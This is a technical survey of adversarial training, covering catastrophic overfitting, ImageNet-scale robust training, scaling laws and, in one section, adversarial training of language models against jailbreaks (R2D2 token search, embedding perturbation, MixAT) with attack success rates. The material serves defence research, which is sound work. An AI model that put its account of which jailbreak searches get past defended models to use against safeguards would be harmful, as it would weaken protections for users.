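*Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training* (Andriushchenko and Flammarion, 2020) records one collapse. Around the 23rd pass through CIFAR-10, accuracy under PGD fell from 40.1% to 0.0%, while accuracy under FGSM jumped from 43.5% to 86.7%. Gradient alignment dropped from 0.95 to 0.05. This is the cosine similarity between the pixel gradient at an image and the gradient at a random point within the budget. An alignment of 1 means that the loss is linear, so a one-step attack finds the worst change.

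The same thing happened in a single-layer network with four filters. One filter had become an edge detector, which amplifies fine noise, and setting it to zero raised alignment from 0.08 to 0.71. In deep networks, the problem could not be traced to particular filters.

Researchers disagree about why a random start helps. Wong and colleagues thought that it exposes the network to changes of every size, and Kim and colleagues later blamed the collapse on the lack of intermediate sizes. Andriushchenko and Flammarion tested this by altering PGD training so that every pixel always moved by exactly ε, which ruled out intermediate sizes. The network did not collapse, and its robust accuracy was 50.6%, compared with 50.5% for normal PGD training. A lack of intermediate sizes is therefore not enough to cause the collapse, although it may matter when the attack takes only one step.

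Their explanation is that a random start makes the total change smaller on average, because the gradient step often partly cancels the random one, and that a straight-line approximation is more accurate over short distances. Plain FGSM training with the step cut from 8 to 7 and no randomness did almost as well as training with a random start (45.4% against 45.6%, both stopped early). If this explanation is right, training with a random start should fail at a large enough budget, and at ε = 10 its robust accuracy was 0%. Free training and two-step PGD training also collapsed, at still larger budgets.

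*Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) found that a collapsing network almost completely loses the features that several classes share. *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (2026) compares the collapse to a backdoor, a hidden association between a trigger pattern and a response. Such triggers resemble the telltale patterns behind label leaking.

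The most detailed account of catastrophic overfitting so far is Pan (2026), *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*. Pan retrained a network with plain FGSM and saved its weights every 100 batches, together with a running average of the weights. Between two consecutive saves, accuracy under PGD fell from 44% to 11% while clean accuracy rose from 73% to 80%. The averaged weights kept a PGD accuracy of 44% to 46% throughout. Pan then interpolated in a straight line from the averaged weights to the collapsed ones. Along that line, the training loss changed by no more than 7.5%, but about 70% of the robustness disappeared. Because the loss is nearly flat in that direction, training barely pushes the weights back.

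### Remedies and what they cost

Andriushchenko and Flammarion's remedy, GradAlign, penalises differences between the gradient at an image and the gradient at a nearby random point. It prevented collapse on CIFAR-10 even at ε = 32, but differentiating a gradient made training three times slower than with plain FGSM. Other methods, which *SORA* (2026) surveys, add more noise, penalise abnormal adversarial examples or adapt the size of the attack step.

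Pan and Yao compared more than twenty methods using the same small networks, the same training schedule and no additional data. These are some of their results at ε = 8, averaged over three runs:

| Method | CIFAR-10, AutoAttack | Minutes | Tiny-ImageNet, AutoAttack | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain FGSM | 37.3% | 33 | 14.9% | 135 |
| Random start | 43.1% | 32 | 16.3% | 135 |
| Free | 44.3% | 33 | 13.5% | 138 |
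| GradAlign | 48.0% | 94 | 17.9% | 599 |
| N-FGSM | 47.8% | 32 | 18.8% | 136 |
| NuAT | 50.1% | 49 | 10.2% | 255 |
| LIET | 50.0% | 43 | 19.9% | 191 |
| PGD with weight averaging | 50.5% | 117 | 19.8% | 476 |

N-FGSM uses a larger random start and omits the clipping. NuAT penalises differences between the network's outputs on clean and attacked images, and LIET removes information about the label from training. The best one-step methods come within half a point of PGD on CIFAR-10 in less than half the time. But NuAT, the best one-step method on CIFAR-10, is the worst on Tiny-ImageNet, and results with the plain random start varied by more than five points between runs on CIFAR-10. Anyone who can do only one large run has reason to care about that variation as much as the average.

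Pan's own remedy resets the weights to their running average whenever accuracy under PGD on a held-out set falls more than 8 points below its best value. Combined with a stronger one-step method, this reached 50.45% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack in about half the time of PGD training. The timing of the reset matters a great deal. In one run, a threshold of 8 points led to a final accuracy of 50.6%, while a threshold of 10 reset the weights one pass later and led to 7.9%.

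The reset doesn't work for plain FGSM training, where the average also drifts eventually. None of the four CIFAR-10 runs with the reset collapsed, but Pan points out that four runs cannot rule out a collapse rate as high as 53%.

Nearly all of this evidence comes from small images. On ImageNet, Andriushchenko and Flammarion saw no collapse at ε = 2 or 4, even with plain FGSM. At ε = 6, FGSM with a random start collapsed after three passes and plain FGSM did not, the reverse of the pattern on CIFAR-10. They did not have the resources to repeat the runs, so chance may explain the reversal.

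### Why attacks on text cost more

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. It first converts each token into a list of numbers called an embedding. The gradient shows which small change to an embedding would help the attacker, but a user can type only whole tokens, and a small change almost never produces another token's embedding. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁵ possible sequences of ten tokens. Attack programs therefore have to search, and each candidate they test requires a forward pass.

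*HarmBench* (2024) introduced R2D2, a form of adversarial training based on such a search. To save time, the program kept a pool of 180 adversarial prompts and improved only eight of them at each iteration. Training a model with 7 billion weights still took 16 hours on eight A100 GPUs, or 128 GPU-hours. Afterwards, the token search succeeded against it in 5.9% of test cases, compared with 31.8% against Llama 2 7B Chat, a Meta model of the same size.

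Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*, avoided the search by attacking the embeddings directly, as PGD attacks pixels:

δₜ₊₁ = δₜ + α · sign(∇ log p(ŷ | x + δₜ))

Here x is the list of embeddings for a harmful request, ŷ is a harmful answer and p is the probability that the model gives it. The perturbation budget limits how far each embedding may move. After ten steps, the weight update makes a refusal more likely and the harmful answer less likely. One version of the method also trains on ordinary conversations, which helps the model stay useful.

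| | Token search (R2D2) | Embedding perturbation |
|---|---|---|
| Forward passes per adversarial example | 2,565 | 10 |
| Backward passes per adversarial example | 5 | 10 |
| Examples per weight update | 256 | 64 |
| Seconds per weight update, one A100 GPU | 1,567.8 | 3.2 |

Generating one adversarial example takes 2,570 passes with token search and 20 with embedding perturbation, a ratio of 128.5. The time per update differs by a factor of 490, or about 122 after adjusting for batch size. Xhonneux and colleagues estimate a 299-fold saving over a whole training run, but they assume 2,000 updates for R2D2. *HarmBench* reports 500, which would reduce the saving to about 75-fold.

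Ten attack steps make training roughly ten times slower than ordinary fine-tuning. Xhonneux and colleagues also tried a single full-size step, the counterpart of FGSM training, and got similar robustness but a slightly worse trade-off between robustness and usefulness.

Perturbed embeddings usually match no text that anyone could type, so training on them helps less reliably against real text attacks. *MixAT* (2025) tested defended versions of the model Zephyr-7B with a range of text attacks and counted the share of harmful requests for which at least one attack succeeded. That share was 70.0% after embedding training and 77.5% after R2D2, so R2D2's compute-heavy search did not give broad protection either. MixAT first rewords each request persuasively, which takes little compute, and then perturbs the embeddings of the reworded version, which lowered the share to 15.0%. Adding examples from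 token search reduced it to 7.5% but made training eight times as expensive.

Searching over fewer tokens also reduces the computation each attack needs. *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models* (2026) cites theoretical and experimental evidence that training against short adversarial additions to a prompt also protects against much longer ones, with the protected length growing as the square of the length used in training.

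Training against token search still has an advantage when prompts are very short. In *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates* (2026), attacks added ten tokens to prompts of 12 to 20 tokens. They succeeded 88% of the time after training that perturbed the model's internal values, and 52% of the time after the paper's own variant, which takes less compute. R2D2, which trains against token search, remained the strongest defence.

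## Multi-step adversarial training from ImageNet to a billion images

A 2016 study failed to make multi-step training work on ImageNet. Kannan and colleagues reported in 2018 that they had succeeded, but nearly all the robustness they had measured soon disappeared under longer attacks. Other groups have since trained models that correctly classify about 71% of ImageNet images under AutoAttack, though that test usually uses a budget of ε = 4, a quarter of the largest budget in the 2016 study.

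### Adversarial logit pairing

Kannan and colleagues trained Inception v3 on 53 workers, each with one P100 GPU. For every update, 50 workers contributed gradients for 32 images each, and three served as backups. The researchers had first let each worker update the weights without waiting for the others, but many gradients were out of date and training converged poorly. With synchronised updates, a run took about six days.

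PGD training alone gave only 3.9% white-box accuracy, so they added a second term to the loss:

loss = J + λ · average over the batch of ‖f(x) − f(x_adv)‖²

Here J is the usual loss on clean and attacked images, f gives the network's logits, and λ sets the weight of the new term. Ordinary adversarial training teaches a network that a photograph of a cat and its attacked version both belong to the class "cat", but not that they are two versions of the same photograph. The new term teaches this by penalising any difference between their logits. Kannan and colleagues called this adversarial logit pairing.

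Accuracy rose to 27.9% with logit pairing, and a ResNet-101 trained the same way reached 30.2%. The attacks in these tests targeted a particular wrong label, perturbed the image by up to ε = 16, and took at most ten steps.

Ten attack steps were too few to test the defence reliably. Later in 2018, Logan Engstrom, Andrew Ilyas and Anish Athalye found that it had 0% accuracy, as Xie and Yuille recount. When Xie and Yuille then retrained the ResNet-101 with the published settings, it classified 38.1% of images correctly under ten steps of PGD and 2.1% under 2,000.

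They traced most of the weakness to the attack used in training. Under ten steps of PGD, a ResNet-152 trained with logit pairing against 10-step attacks scored 47.3%, and one trained against 30-step attacks scored 48.8%. Under 2,000 steps, the scores were 3.3% and 23.0%, a difference in robustness that the ten-step test barely showed.

Adversarial examples made on the logit-paired network lowered the accuracy of Tramèr and colleagues' ensemble-trained Inception v3 from 66.6% to 47.1%, another result from the 2018 work and one that does not depend on the failed claim. Kannan and colleagues suggested that these examples transferred well because the source network had been trained on multi-step attacks.

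### Separate statistics for clean and attacked images

Xie and Yuille compared several ways of training a ResNet-152 at ε = 16 against 30 steps of PGD. They tested each network with a 2,000-step attack towards a randomly chosen wrong label. Training on equal numbers of clean and attacked images gave 20.9% accuracy under this attack, and adding logit pairing gave 23.0%. Removing all clean images from the training batches helped much more, raising accuracy to 39.2%.

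They blamed batch normalisation for the harm that clean images did, because it rescales internal values using statistics from the whole batch. Attacked images produce larger and more variable internal values than clean ones. If one value averages 1 on clean images and 3 on attacked ones, a batch with equal numbers of each averages 2, which suits neither.

To test the explanation, Xie and Yuille gave the network two sets of batch normalisation layers, one for clean images and one for attacked images, and shared all the other weights. They also tried group normalisation, which calculates its statistics for each image separately rather than across the batch.

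| Training of the ResNet-152 | Clean images | PGD, 2,000 steps, ε = 16 |
|---|---|---|
| Attacked images only | 62.3% | 39.2% |
| Both kinds, separate statistics (attacked set in use) | 64.4% | 38.3% |
| Both kinds, group normalisation | 67.5% | 39.0% |

Both changes recovered nearly all the robustness while keeping clean images in training, which supports the explanation. With the clean set of layers, the same network classified 79.3% of clean images correctly, slightly more than the 78.9% of an ordinary ResNet-152. But a user can't get both this clean accuracy and the 38.3% accuracy under attack, because they have to choose one set of layers before knowing whether an image is clean or attacked.

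Separate statistics also made training less sensitive to attack strength. When Xie and Yuille cut the attack from 30 steps to 5, the network with shared statistics lost all its robustness, the one with separate statistics lost 7.1 points, and the one trained only on attacked images lost 3.3 points.

Xie and Yuille found that mixed batches did not cause this problem at ε = 8, and earlier work had successfully mixed clean and adversarial images on small data sets. Vision transformers, which most of the later record-setting models use, avoid the problem because they normalise each image separately.

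Xie and Yuille also took the network trained only on attacked images and refitted just its normalisation layers on clean images, which raised clean accuracy from 62.3% to 73%. Refitting an ordinary network's normalisation layers on attacked images left it with 0% accuracy under attack. The convolutional filters therefore have to learn from attacked images for the network to be robust, while the normalisation layers account for much of the clean accuracy lost in such training.

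Batch normalisation also behaves differently after training, when it uses averages stored during training instead of the statistics of a single batch. Using the stored averages for the last ten passes of training raised robust accuracy from 39.2% to 42.2% without extra computation.

Xie and Yuille then made the networks deeper. Going from 152 to 338 layers added 2.4 points of accuracy under attack, whereas the same change in ordinary training added only 0.5 points of clean accuracy. Robustness was still growing at 638 layers. The 638-layer network also classified 68.7% of clean images correctly, 6.1 points more than the adversarially trained ResNet-152. These results support a guess Kurakin and colleagues made in 2016, that multi-step training might need much larger models. The earlier failure had other causes too, since a ResNet-152 can become fairly robust if the attack and the normalisation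 are right.

### Pre-training, augmentation and a gentler first layer

By 2023, researchers had largely settled on AutoAttack at ε = 4 as the test for ImageNet. Its results are not comparable with those above, because the smaller budget makes defence easier while counting any wrong label as a successful attack makes it harder.

Singh, Croce and Hein (2023), in *Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet*, looked for a recipe that works across different designs. It has four parts:

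- Start from a network that has already had strong ordinary training.
- Alter the training images heavily, as in modern ordinary training.
- Train for longer, up to 300 passes through the data for the largest comparison.
- Replace the usual input layer with several convolutional layers.

Earlier work had advised against heavy augmentation in adversarial training, but Singh and colleagues found that it helps when the network starts from good weights, particularly in long runs. They trained with an attack that took only two steps per image.

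The change to the input layer has the clearest ablation, meaning a comparison in which only one part of the recipe changes. A vision transformer normally cuts the image into square patches and turns each patch into a list of numbers in a single layer. ConvNeXt, a convolutional network with a more modern design than ResNet, begins in a similar way. Singh and colleagues spread this abrupt reduction over several convolutional layers, called a convolutional stem. They trained the networks only against attacks that limit the change to each pixel value, then also tested them under two limits on the total change, the L2 and L1 norms:

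| Network | Clean | L-infinity | L2 | L1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-T | 72.4% | 48.6% | 38.0% | 14.9% |
| ConvNeXt-T with convolutional stem | 72.7% | 49.5% | 48.4% | 24.5% |
| ViT-S (a small vision transformer) | 69.2% | 44.0% | 37.5% | 15.1% |
| ViT-S with convolutional stem | 72.5% | 48.1% | 50.4% | 26.7% |

The stem improved the transformer on every measure. For ConvNeXt, it made little difference to clean accuracy or to robustness under the attack norm used in training. It added about 10 points under each of the other two norms, so testing under only the training norm would have missed most of the benefit.

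Larger images at test time also made the networks more robust, although Singh and colleagues never trained at the higher resolution. They found this surprising because more pixels give the attacker more to change. When the image width rose from 224 to 320 pixels, the accuracy of a large ConvNeXt with a convolutional stem rose from 57.7% to 59.4% under the L-infinity attack and from 22.2% to 33.8% under the L1 attack. Part of the L1 gain is probably an artefact, because the limit on the total change stays fixed while the number of pixels doubles, so the attacker can change each pixel less on average.

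The best earlier ImageNet score was 59.6%, from a Swin-L with almost 200 million weights. A 300-pass run against three-step attacks had produced it.

### AdvXL and a billion images

In *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2024) raised the number of weights to about 1 billion and the number of training images to more than 1 billion. Full-strength adversarial training at that scale would have taken far too much compute, so their method, AdvXL, does most of the training on small images with weak attacks and finishes with a short period of training on full-size images with stronger attacks.

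A vision transformer's computation depends mainly on how many patches it processes. An image of 112 by 112 pixels has a quarter as many patches as one of 224 by 224, so each pass through the network takes about a quarter of the compute. The default pre-training attack takes one step instead of three, which cuts the passes per image from four to two. Together, these changes reduce the compute for each pre-training image to about an eighth.

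Wang, Li and colleagues tested these shortcuts on ImageNet with ViT-B/16, a vision transformer with 87 million weights. They measured robust accuracy with 20 steps of PGD at ε = 4. With full-size pre-training, the network scored 75.5% on clean images and 54.5% under attack. Shrinking the images to 112 pixels lowered the scores to 73.0% and 52.5%. Hiding a random three-quarters of the patches saves the same amount of compute, but robust accuracy fell to 46.5%. Shrinking loses detail but keeps the whole scene, which may be why it reduced robust accuracy less.

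The number of attack steps used in pre-training hardly affected the final robust accuracy, which was 52.5%, 52.6% and 52.5% for one, two and three steps. It mattered more in the final stage, where one step gave 50.6% and three steps gave 52.5%. Without the final stage, the network pre-trained on 112-pixel images scored only 39.3%. Using the same extra compute for longer pre-training was much less effective than using it for the final stage.

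Labelled images were the other shortage, since even the extended ImageNet-21K has only about 13 million. Photographs from the web usually come with captions, so Wang, Li and colleagues trained on those instead. They used CLIP's approach of matching images with text. An image encoder and a text encoder turn images and captions into lists of numbers, and the similarity sᵢⱼ measures how well image i fits caption j. The probability that image i belongs with its own caption is:

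pᵢ = exp(sᵢᵢ / τ) / Σⱼ exp(sᵢⱼ / τ)

The number τ controls how sharply the probability favours the best match. The loss is the average of −log pᵢ over the batch, together with the same quantity for matching captions to images. The attack changes the image to raise this loss, so that its own caption fits worse than others in the batch. Training then adjusts the image encoder to restore the match, while the text encoder stays frozen. The model can classify a photograph by comparing it with text for each possible label.

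The next table shows how accuracy changed as the runs grew. Compute is relative to the first row, and robust accuracy again comes from 20 steps of PGD:

| Network | Largest training set | Compute | Clean | Robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | ImageNet, 1.3 million images | 1 | 73.0% | 52.5% |
| ViT-L/16 | ImageNet | 3.4 | 74.8% | 54.7% |
| ViT-H/14 | ImageNet | 11 | 76.5% | 54.9% |
| ViT-L/16 | ImageNet-21K | 3.4 | 75.8% | 56.1% |
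| ViT-L/16, longer training | ImageNet-21K | 6.8 | 77.2% | 58.3% |
| ViT-H/14, longer training | ImageNet-21K | 16 | 79.0% | 60.5% |
| ViT-L/16, longer training | LAION-400M, 400 million images | 18 | 80.5% | 62.2% |
| ViT-H/14, longer training | DataComp-1B, 1.3 billion images | 77 | 83.3% | 68.2% |

Replacing the large transformer, ViT-L, with the larger ViT-H added only 0.2 points of robustness on ImageNet and took more than three times the compute. On ImageNet-21K, the same replacement added 2.2 points, so a bigger network needs more data to benefit much from its size. More varied data also helped by itself. ViT-L gained 1.4 points from training on ImageNet-21K, with no more images in total but fewer repeats. The last two rows change several things at once, so they don't show how much each change contributed.

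The better architecture also depended on scale. On ImageNet alone, a ConvNeXt was 1.7 points more robust than a transformer of similar size, but with LAION-400M, a larger transformer beat a larger ConvNeXt by 3.7 points.

The final model, ViT-g/14, has 1.01 billion weights. It was trained on 5.12 billion images at 84 pixels, counting repeats, then 38.4 million at 224 pixels and 6.4 million at 336. Training used about 12 times as much compute as the previous record-holder. Wang, Li and colleagues estimate that full-size images and strong attacks throughout would have raised this to about 250 times. Even with smaller images and weaker attacks for part of the run, training at this scale takes thousands of GPU-days or their equivalent.

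They tested it with AutoAttack under three norms, with pixel values running from 0 to 1. The L-infinity budget was 4/255, the usual ε = 4. The L2 budget, which limits the square root of the sum of the squared changes, was 2. The L1 budget, which limits the sum of the absolute changes, was 75, enough to change 75 pixel values from 0 to 1.

| Model | Clean | L-infinity, ε = 4/255 | L2, ε = 2 | L1, ε = 75 |
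|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swin-L | 78.9% | 59.6% | not reported | not reported |
| ConvNeXt-L with convolutional stem, 320 pixels | 78.2% | 59.4% | 56.2% | 33.8% |
| AdvXL, ViT-H/14 | 83.9% | 69.8% | 69.8% | 46.0% |
| AdvXL, ViT-g/14 | 83.9% | 71.0% | 70.4% | 46.7% |

AdvXL improved robust accuracy over the earlier models by 11 to 14 points under every norm, although it trained only against L-infinity attacks. Clean accuracy rose as well. Its ViT-g model misclassifies 16.1% of images without an attack, and AutoAttack raises that error rate by 12.9 points.

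Higher resolution probably accounts for a little of the gain. ViT-H scored 68.2% under PGD at 224 pixels. After the extra training at 336 pixels, it scored 69.8% under AutoAttack, a stronger test. Moving from ViT-H to ViT-g took 60% more compute and added only 1.2 points under the L-infinity norm.

### Synthetic images and the current record

Generated images can also make up for the shortage of labelled photographs, because an image generator can produce as many examples of each class as needed. Earlier attempts to use them on ImageNet had brought only limited improvements. Wu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling and Taming Adversarial Training with Synthetic Data*, increased both the amount of synthetic data and the size of the model, and reached 71.54% accuracy under AutoAttack.

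While scaling up, Wu and colleagues noticed that the training loss began to oscillate. The oscillation led to adversarial overfitting, in which a network becomes more robust on its training images than on new ones. They adjusted their training strategy to reduce the oscillation, and credit the final result mainly to synthetic data and larger models.

If their budget was the usual ε = 4, their score is half a point above AdvXL's and appears to be the highest for ImageNet. That gap is about 27 images on AdvXL's test set of 5,000, so it is weak evidence of which approach is better.

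Public rankings can lag behind such results. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) collected 30 robust ImageNet models from RobustBench. AdvXL's ViT-g cannot have been among them, because its clean accuracy is 83.9% and none of the 30 exceeded 81.5%. The most robust of them scored 62.12% at ε = 4. It was a Swin-L with MeanSparse, which suppresses small variations in a trained network's internal values.

AutoAttack can overstate the robustness of networks with added components of this kind. On CIFAR-10, a different network with MeanSparse scored 75.28% under AutoAttack, but RobustBench lists it at 73.10% under an attack adapted to the component.

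### Robust image encoders for vision-language models

Few developers can afford a training run like AdvXL's, but many vision-language models share an image encoder that is small enough to retrain. LLaVA, for example, uses CLIP's encoder to turn a picture into numbers, which its language model takes as input. A developer can make this encoder robust once, put it back, and leave the language model unchanged.

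*Dual Adversarial Fine-tuning for Enhancing Robustness of Large Vision Language Model* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares ways of doing this at ε = 2. One earlier method, TeCoA, attacks ImageNet photographs and trains the encoder to match them with text containing the correct label. This improves classification under attack, but a label such as "crane" omits what the crane is doing, and the improvement carries over poorly to captioning images and answering questions about them.

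Another method, FARE, needs no labels. It keeps a frozen copy of the original encoder and minimises this distance:

‖F_original(x) − F_new(x_adv)‖²

F_original(x) is the original encoder's output for the clean image, and F_new(x_adv) is the new encoder's output for the attacked image. If the two outputs are close, the language model receives nearly the same numbers as before, so the robustness can carry over to any task that uses them. Wang, Zhang and colleagues argue that FARE is still weak against attacks that target the match between images and text.

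Their own method, DAFT, adds that match to the loss, pulling the attacked image towards its full caption and away from the most similar caption belonging to another image in the batch. They report better robustness than earlier methods in classification, captioning and question answering. In one example, LLaVA described an attacked picture of a crane as a giraffe when it used the encoders from TeCoA and FARE, but mentioned a crane lifting concrete when it used DAFT's.

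Replacing the encoder protects only against changes to the image. A text jailbreak goes straight to the language model, which has had no additional training.

### Larger budgets and other kinds of change

An ImageNet score at ε = 4 is a poor guide to robustness at a larger budget, because robustness can fall quickly outside the range used in training. One network trained at ε = 8 with NuAT, a one-step method, had 53% accuracy under 50 steps of PGD at that budget but only 22% at ε = 16. AdvXL's scores cover only the three budgets in the table above.

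The three norms also leave out changes such as covering part of an object or redrawing a photograph as a cartoon. *The Impact of Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* tested 36 vision models, trained on between 1.2 million and 22 billion images, against six kinds of change, including masks, image corruptions and style shifts. Ten times as much training data reduced the attacks' success rate by only about 3.2% on average. At that rate, going from ImageNet to a billion images would reduce it by less than 10%. The models were supervised, self-supervised and contrastive, so the result is more about data in general than about adversarial training.

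### Accuracy lost on ordinary images

Papers on robust models usually report clean accuracy, but not the accuracy the same network would reach with ordinary training. Bunzel made this comparison for the 30 ImageNet models from RobustBench, which averaged 73.1% on clean images and 46.7% under AutoAttack at ε = 4. Their clean accuracy was on average 8.5 points lower than that of the same design after ordinary training. The largest drop was 20.5 points, while one model was 0.4 points more accurate.

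The real loss of accuracy may be larger, because Bunzel used accuracies from the original training recipes for many of the ordinary networks, and newer recipes do better. The best ordinary ImageNet model of any design reached 91.0%. The average robust model was 17.9 points behind it, and AdvXL's ViT-g is 7.1 points behind.

Whether the loss is worthwhile depends on how often attacks occur. If an ordinary network gets nothing right under attack and all errors are equally bad, Bunzel's averages imply that the robust network makes fewer errors overall only if more than about 15% of its inputs are attacked (8.5 / (8.5 + 46.7) = 0.154). Someone sorting holiday photographs would do better with the ordinary network. The robust one can be better for a filter that people constantly try to evade, or for a system in which one successful attack does great harm.

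### Agreement with human categories

Adversarial training teaches a network to ignore small changes that people also ignore, so we might expect it to bring the network's categories closer to ours. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (Reznik, Sipper and colleagues, 2026) tested this with four robust classifiers, including a Swin-L and a ConvNeXt-L, all trained against multi-step attacks at ε = 4.

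They used BigGAN, a network that generates images, and a search program that adjusted BigGAN's inputs until two of the classifiers confidently gave the image different labels, such as lion and garbage truck. The search produced 1,008 such images. For each one, ten people from a group of 60 chose between the two labels.

Each of the four classifiers matched people's choices 48.6% to 51.3% of the time on images designed to make it disagree with another classifier. Guessing would give 50%. People could recognise the images, since the majority choice of the other participants matched an individual's choice 85.0% to 86.8% of the time. The classifiers' agreement with people stayed close to 50% even on images that all ten people labelled the same way.

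The 50% figure is less striking than it looks. Exactly one of the two classifiers matches each answer, so the average over all four had to be about 50%. But the design allowed the four to differ. In a simulation by Reznik and colleagues, a classifier with the same categories as people matched them 85.5% to 87.9% of the time, far more often than any of the four did.

Stronger evidence comes from 17 other robust models that were not used to make the images. On average, they agreed with individual participants 67.3% of the time, while participants agreed with each other 81.3% of the time. Peculiarities that the search found in its target models therefore can't be the only reason for the gap.

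The test covered only eight classes, and its generated pictures can look odd. The pictures also lie far outside the small neighbourhoods around real photographs where adversarial training controls a network's answers, so the result does not contradict the models' robustness scores. Among the 17 models, human agreement was not significantly related to size, clean accuracy or accuracy under PGD. Reznik and colleagues conclude that we should not expect further gains on RobustBench alone to bring models closer to human judgement.

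## How much robustness additional compute buys

The ImageNet records came from a handful of very large runs, which cannot show what another tenfold increase in compute would bring. To estimate that, researchers train many models of different sizes and fit a scaling law, a formula that relates a model's performance to the resources used to train it. The simplest kind is a power law:

performance = C × compute^α

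Taking logarithms turns the power law, performance = C · compute^α, into a straight line with slope α, log(performance) = log C + α · log(compute). A hundredfold increase in compute multiplies performance by 10 if α = 0.5, but only by about 1.6 if α = 0.1. Researchers fit the law by choosing the C and α that bring the line closest to the measured results. They often check the line on runs they left out of the fit, then extend it to runs nobody has made, assuming that the same pattern continues. They usually measure compute in floating-point operations, which are single additions or multiplications.

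### A power law from 320 models

Debenedetti, Wan and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Compute Is Not All You Need for Adversarial Robustness*, trained 320 networks on CIFAR-10, using more than 10,000 GPU-hours. They varied the network size (36 million to 266 million weights), the number of attack steps (1 to 10), the length of training, the activation function and the loss. Some runs also used a million synthetic images. Compute per run varied by a factor of about a hundred.

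Most of these runs used their compute inefficiently, so a line fitted to all of them would be a poor estimate of the robustness that compute can achieve. Debenedetti and colleagues therefore divided the range of compute into 19 equal bins, kept only the run with the highest AutoAttack accuracy in each, and fitted a power law to those runs. The fit had an exponent of 0.01 and an R² of 0.76.

With an exponent of 0.01, ten times the compute multiplies robust accuracy by 10^0.01, or 1.023, which would raise 60% to 61.4%. Getting from 60% to 70% would take about 5 million times the compute. That figure is very sensitive to rounding in the exponent. An exponent of 0.015 would reduce it to about 29,000 times, but neither increase is practical. Electricity use and carbon emissions grew almost in proportion to compute, with an exponent of 0.95.

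Debenedetti and colleagues report that accuracy in ordinary training grows much faster with compute than robustness does in adversarial training. They did not establish why, but their results suggest that a shortage of data is part of the reason. Robustness rose much faster with compute in the runs that used synthetic images. Even those runs had only a fixed set of one million synthetic images, so extra compute went into larger networks, more attack steps and more passes over the same images. Robustness depended heavily on the choice of loss and on averaging the weights over time in runs without synthetic data, but those choices mattered less, and network size mattered more, when synthetic data was used.

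Debenedetti and colleagues also had trouble reproducing earlier work. One published recipe, for a network with 266 million weights, had a reported accuracy of 63.58% under AutoAttack. They rebuilt it from the paper and the released code, checked their version repeatedly, and got 59.92%. By their scaling law, closing that gap with compute alone would take nearly 400 times as much compute. They suspect that such recipes depend on small details of the set-up.

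This failure also limits what the scaling law can show. Their best network reached 60.14% when the published record was about 71%, so the line describes their training code better than it describes the state of the art. They trained each configuration only once, because a single large run took more than 16 days on four GPUs.

### Adding data quality to the formula

In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) avoided a shortage of data by generating as many CIFAR-10 images as they needed. They trained eight networks, with 6 to 316 million weights, on 5 to 100 million synthetic images, and showed the networks almost every image only once. The images came from seven generator settings, whose quality they measured by FID, a score for how far the statistics of generated images are from those of real ones. Lower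 scores are better, and the settings ranged from 35.54 to 1.65.

Their main formula predicts the loss under attack from the number of weights N, the number of training images D, and the FID:

L = A / N^α + B′ / D^β + E′

The term with N is the loss due to the network being too small, and the term with D is the loss due to having too few images. Both shrink towards zero as N and D grow. E′ is the loss that remains however large the network and the data set become. Data quality affects two of the terms:

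B′ = 9.89 × (1 + FID)^−0.28

E′ = 0.48 × (1 + FID)^0.16

The other constants are A = 6.69, α = 0.24 and β = 0.23. Worse images raise the loss that no amount of scaling removes. They also make B′ smaller, so adding more of them reduces the loss by less.

Bartoldson and colleagues fitted A, B, E, α and β to 40 runs on images from their best generator. They then held those constants fixed and used three other sets of images to find the two exponents for quality. The formula accurately predicted the loss on two sets of images left out of the fit.

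Training compute depends on the same two quantities and is about 7,822 × N × D operations. For language models in ordinary training, the usual figure is 6 × N × D. The constant is much larger here partly because a convolutional network uses each weight at many positions in an image, and partly because every update includes a ten-step attack.

According to the formula, the best way to use more compute is to increase the size of the network and the amount of data at about the same rate. By that standard, the previous record-holder on CIFAR-10, with 267 million weights and 70.69% accuracy under AutoAttack, was too large for the number of images it was trained on. Bartoldson and colleagues used the same compute to train a network with 79 million weights on more images, and it reached 71.59%.

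The largest network in the study has 366 million weights and was trained on 500 million synthetic samples drawn from 300 million different images, with one real CIFAR-10 image for every seven synthetic ones. Training took more than 10²¹ operations. The network reached 93.68% accuracy on clean images and 73.71% under AutoAttack at ε = 8, about three points above the previous AutoAttack record.

### Extending the curve

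The published constants are enough to work out what more compute should bring. For a network the size of the record-holder, with an FID of 1.65:

- The network term is 6.69 / 366,000,000^0.24 = 0.059.
- The data term is 7.53 / 500,000,000^0.23 = 0.075.
- The remaining loss is 0.48 × 2.65^0.16 = 0.561.

The total loss, L, is 0.695. Bartoldson and colleagues fitted a straight line to convert loss into accuracy, accuracy = 1.2575 − 0.7496 × L, which gives 73.6% here. This is accuracy under 40 steps of PGD, which tends to be about a point higher than accuracy under AutoAttack. The formula therefore implies about 72.6% under AutoAttack, about one point below the real network's accuracy. The real images in the network's training data may explain the difference.

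The next table applies the same calculation to larger runs, with the network and the data growing equally:

| Run | Weights | Images | Operations | Predicted accuracy under PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Size of the record run | 366 million | 500 million | 1.4 × 10²¹ | 73.6% |
| 100 times the compute | 3.7 billion | 5 billion | 1.4 × 10²³ | 77.8% |
| 10,000 times the compute | 37 billion | 50 billion | 1.4 × 10²⁵ | 80.3% |
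| Unlimited compute and images | – | – | – | 83.7% |
| Size of the record run, perfect generator | 366 million | 500 million | 1.4 × 10²¹ | 78.0% |
| Unlimited compute and images, perfect generator | – | – | – | 89.8% |

The first hundredfold increase in compute adds 4.2 points, and the second adds 2.5. With no extra training compute, a perfect generator (an FID of 0) would add as much as the first hundredfold increase. The predicted ceiling near 90% also assumes a perfect generator. With the best generator Bartoldson and colleagues had, the ceiling is about 84%.

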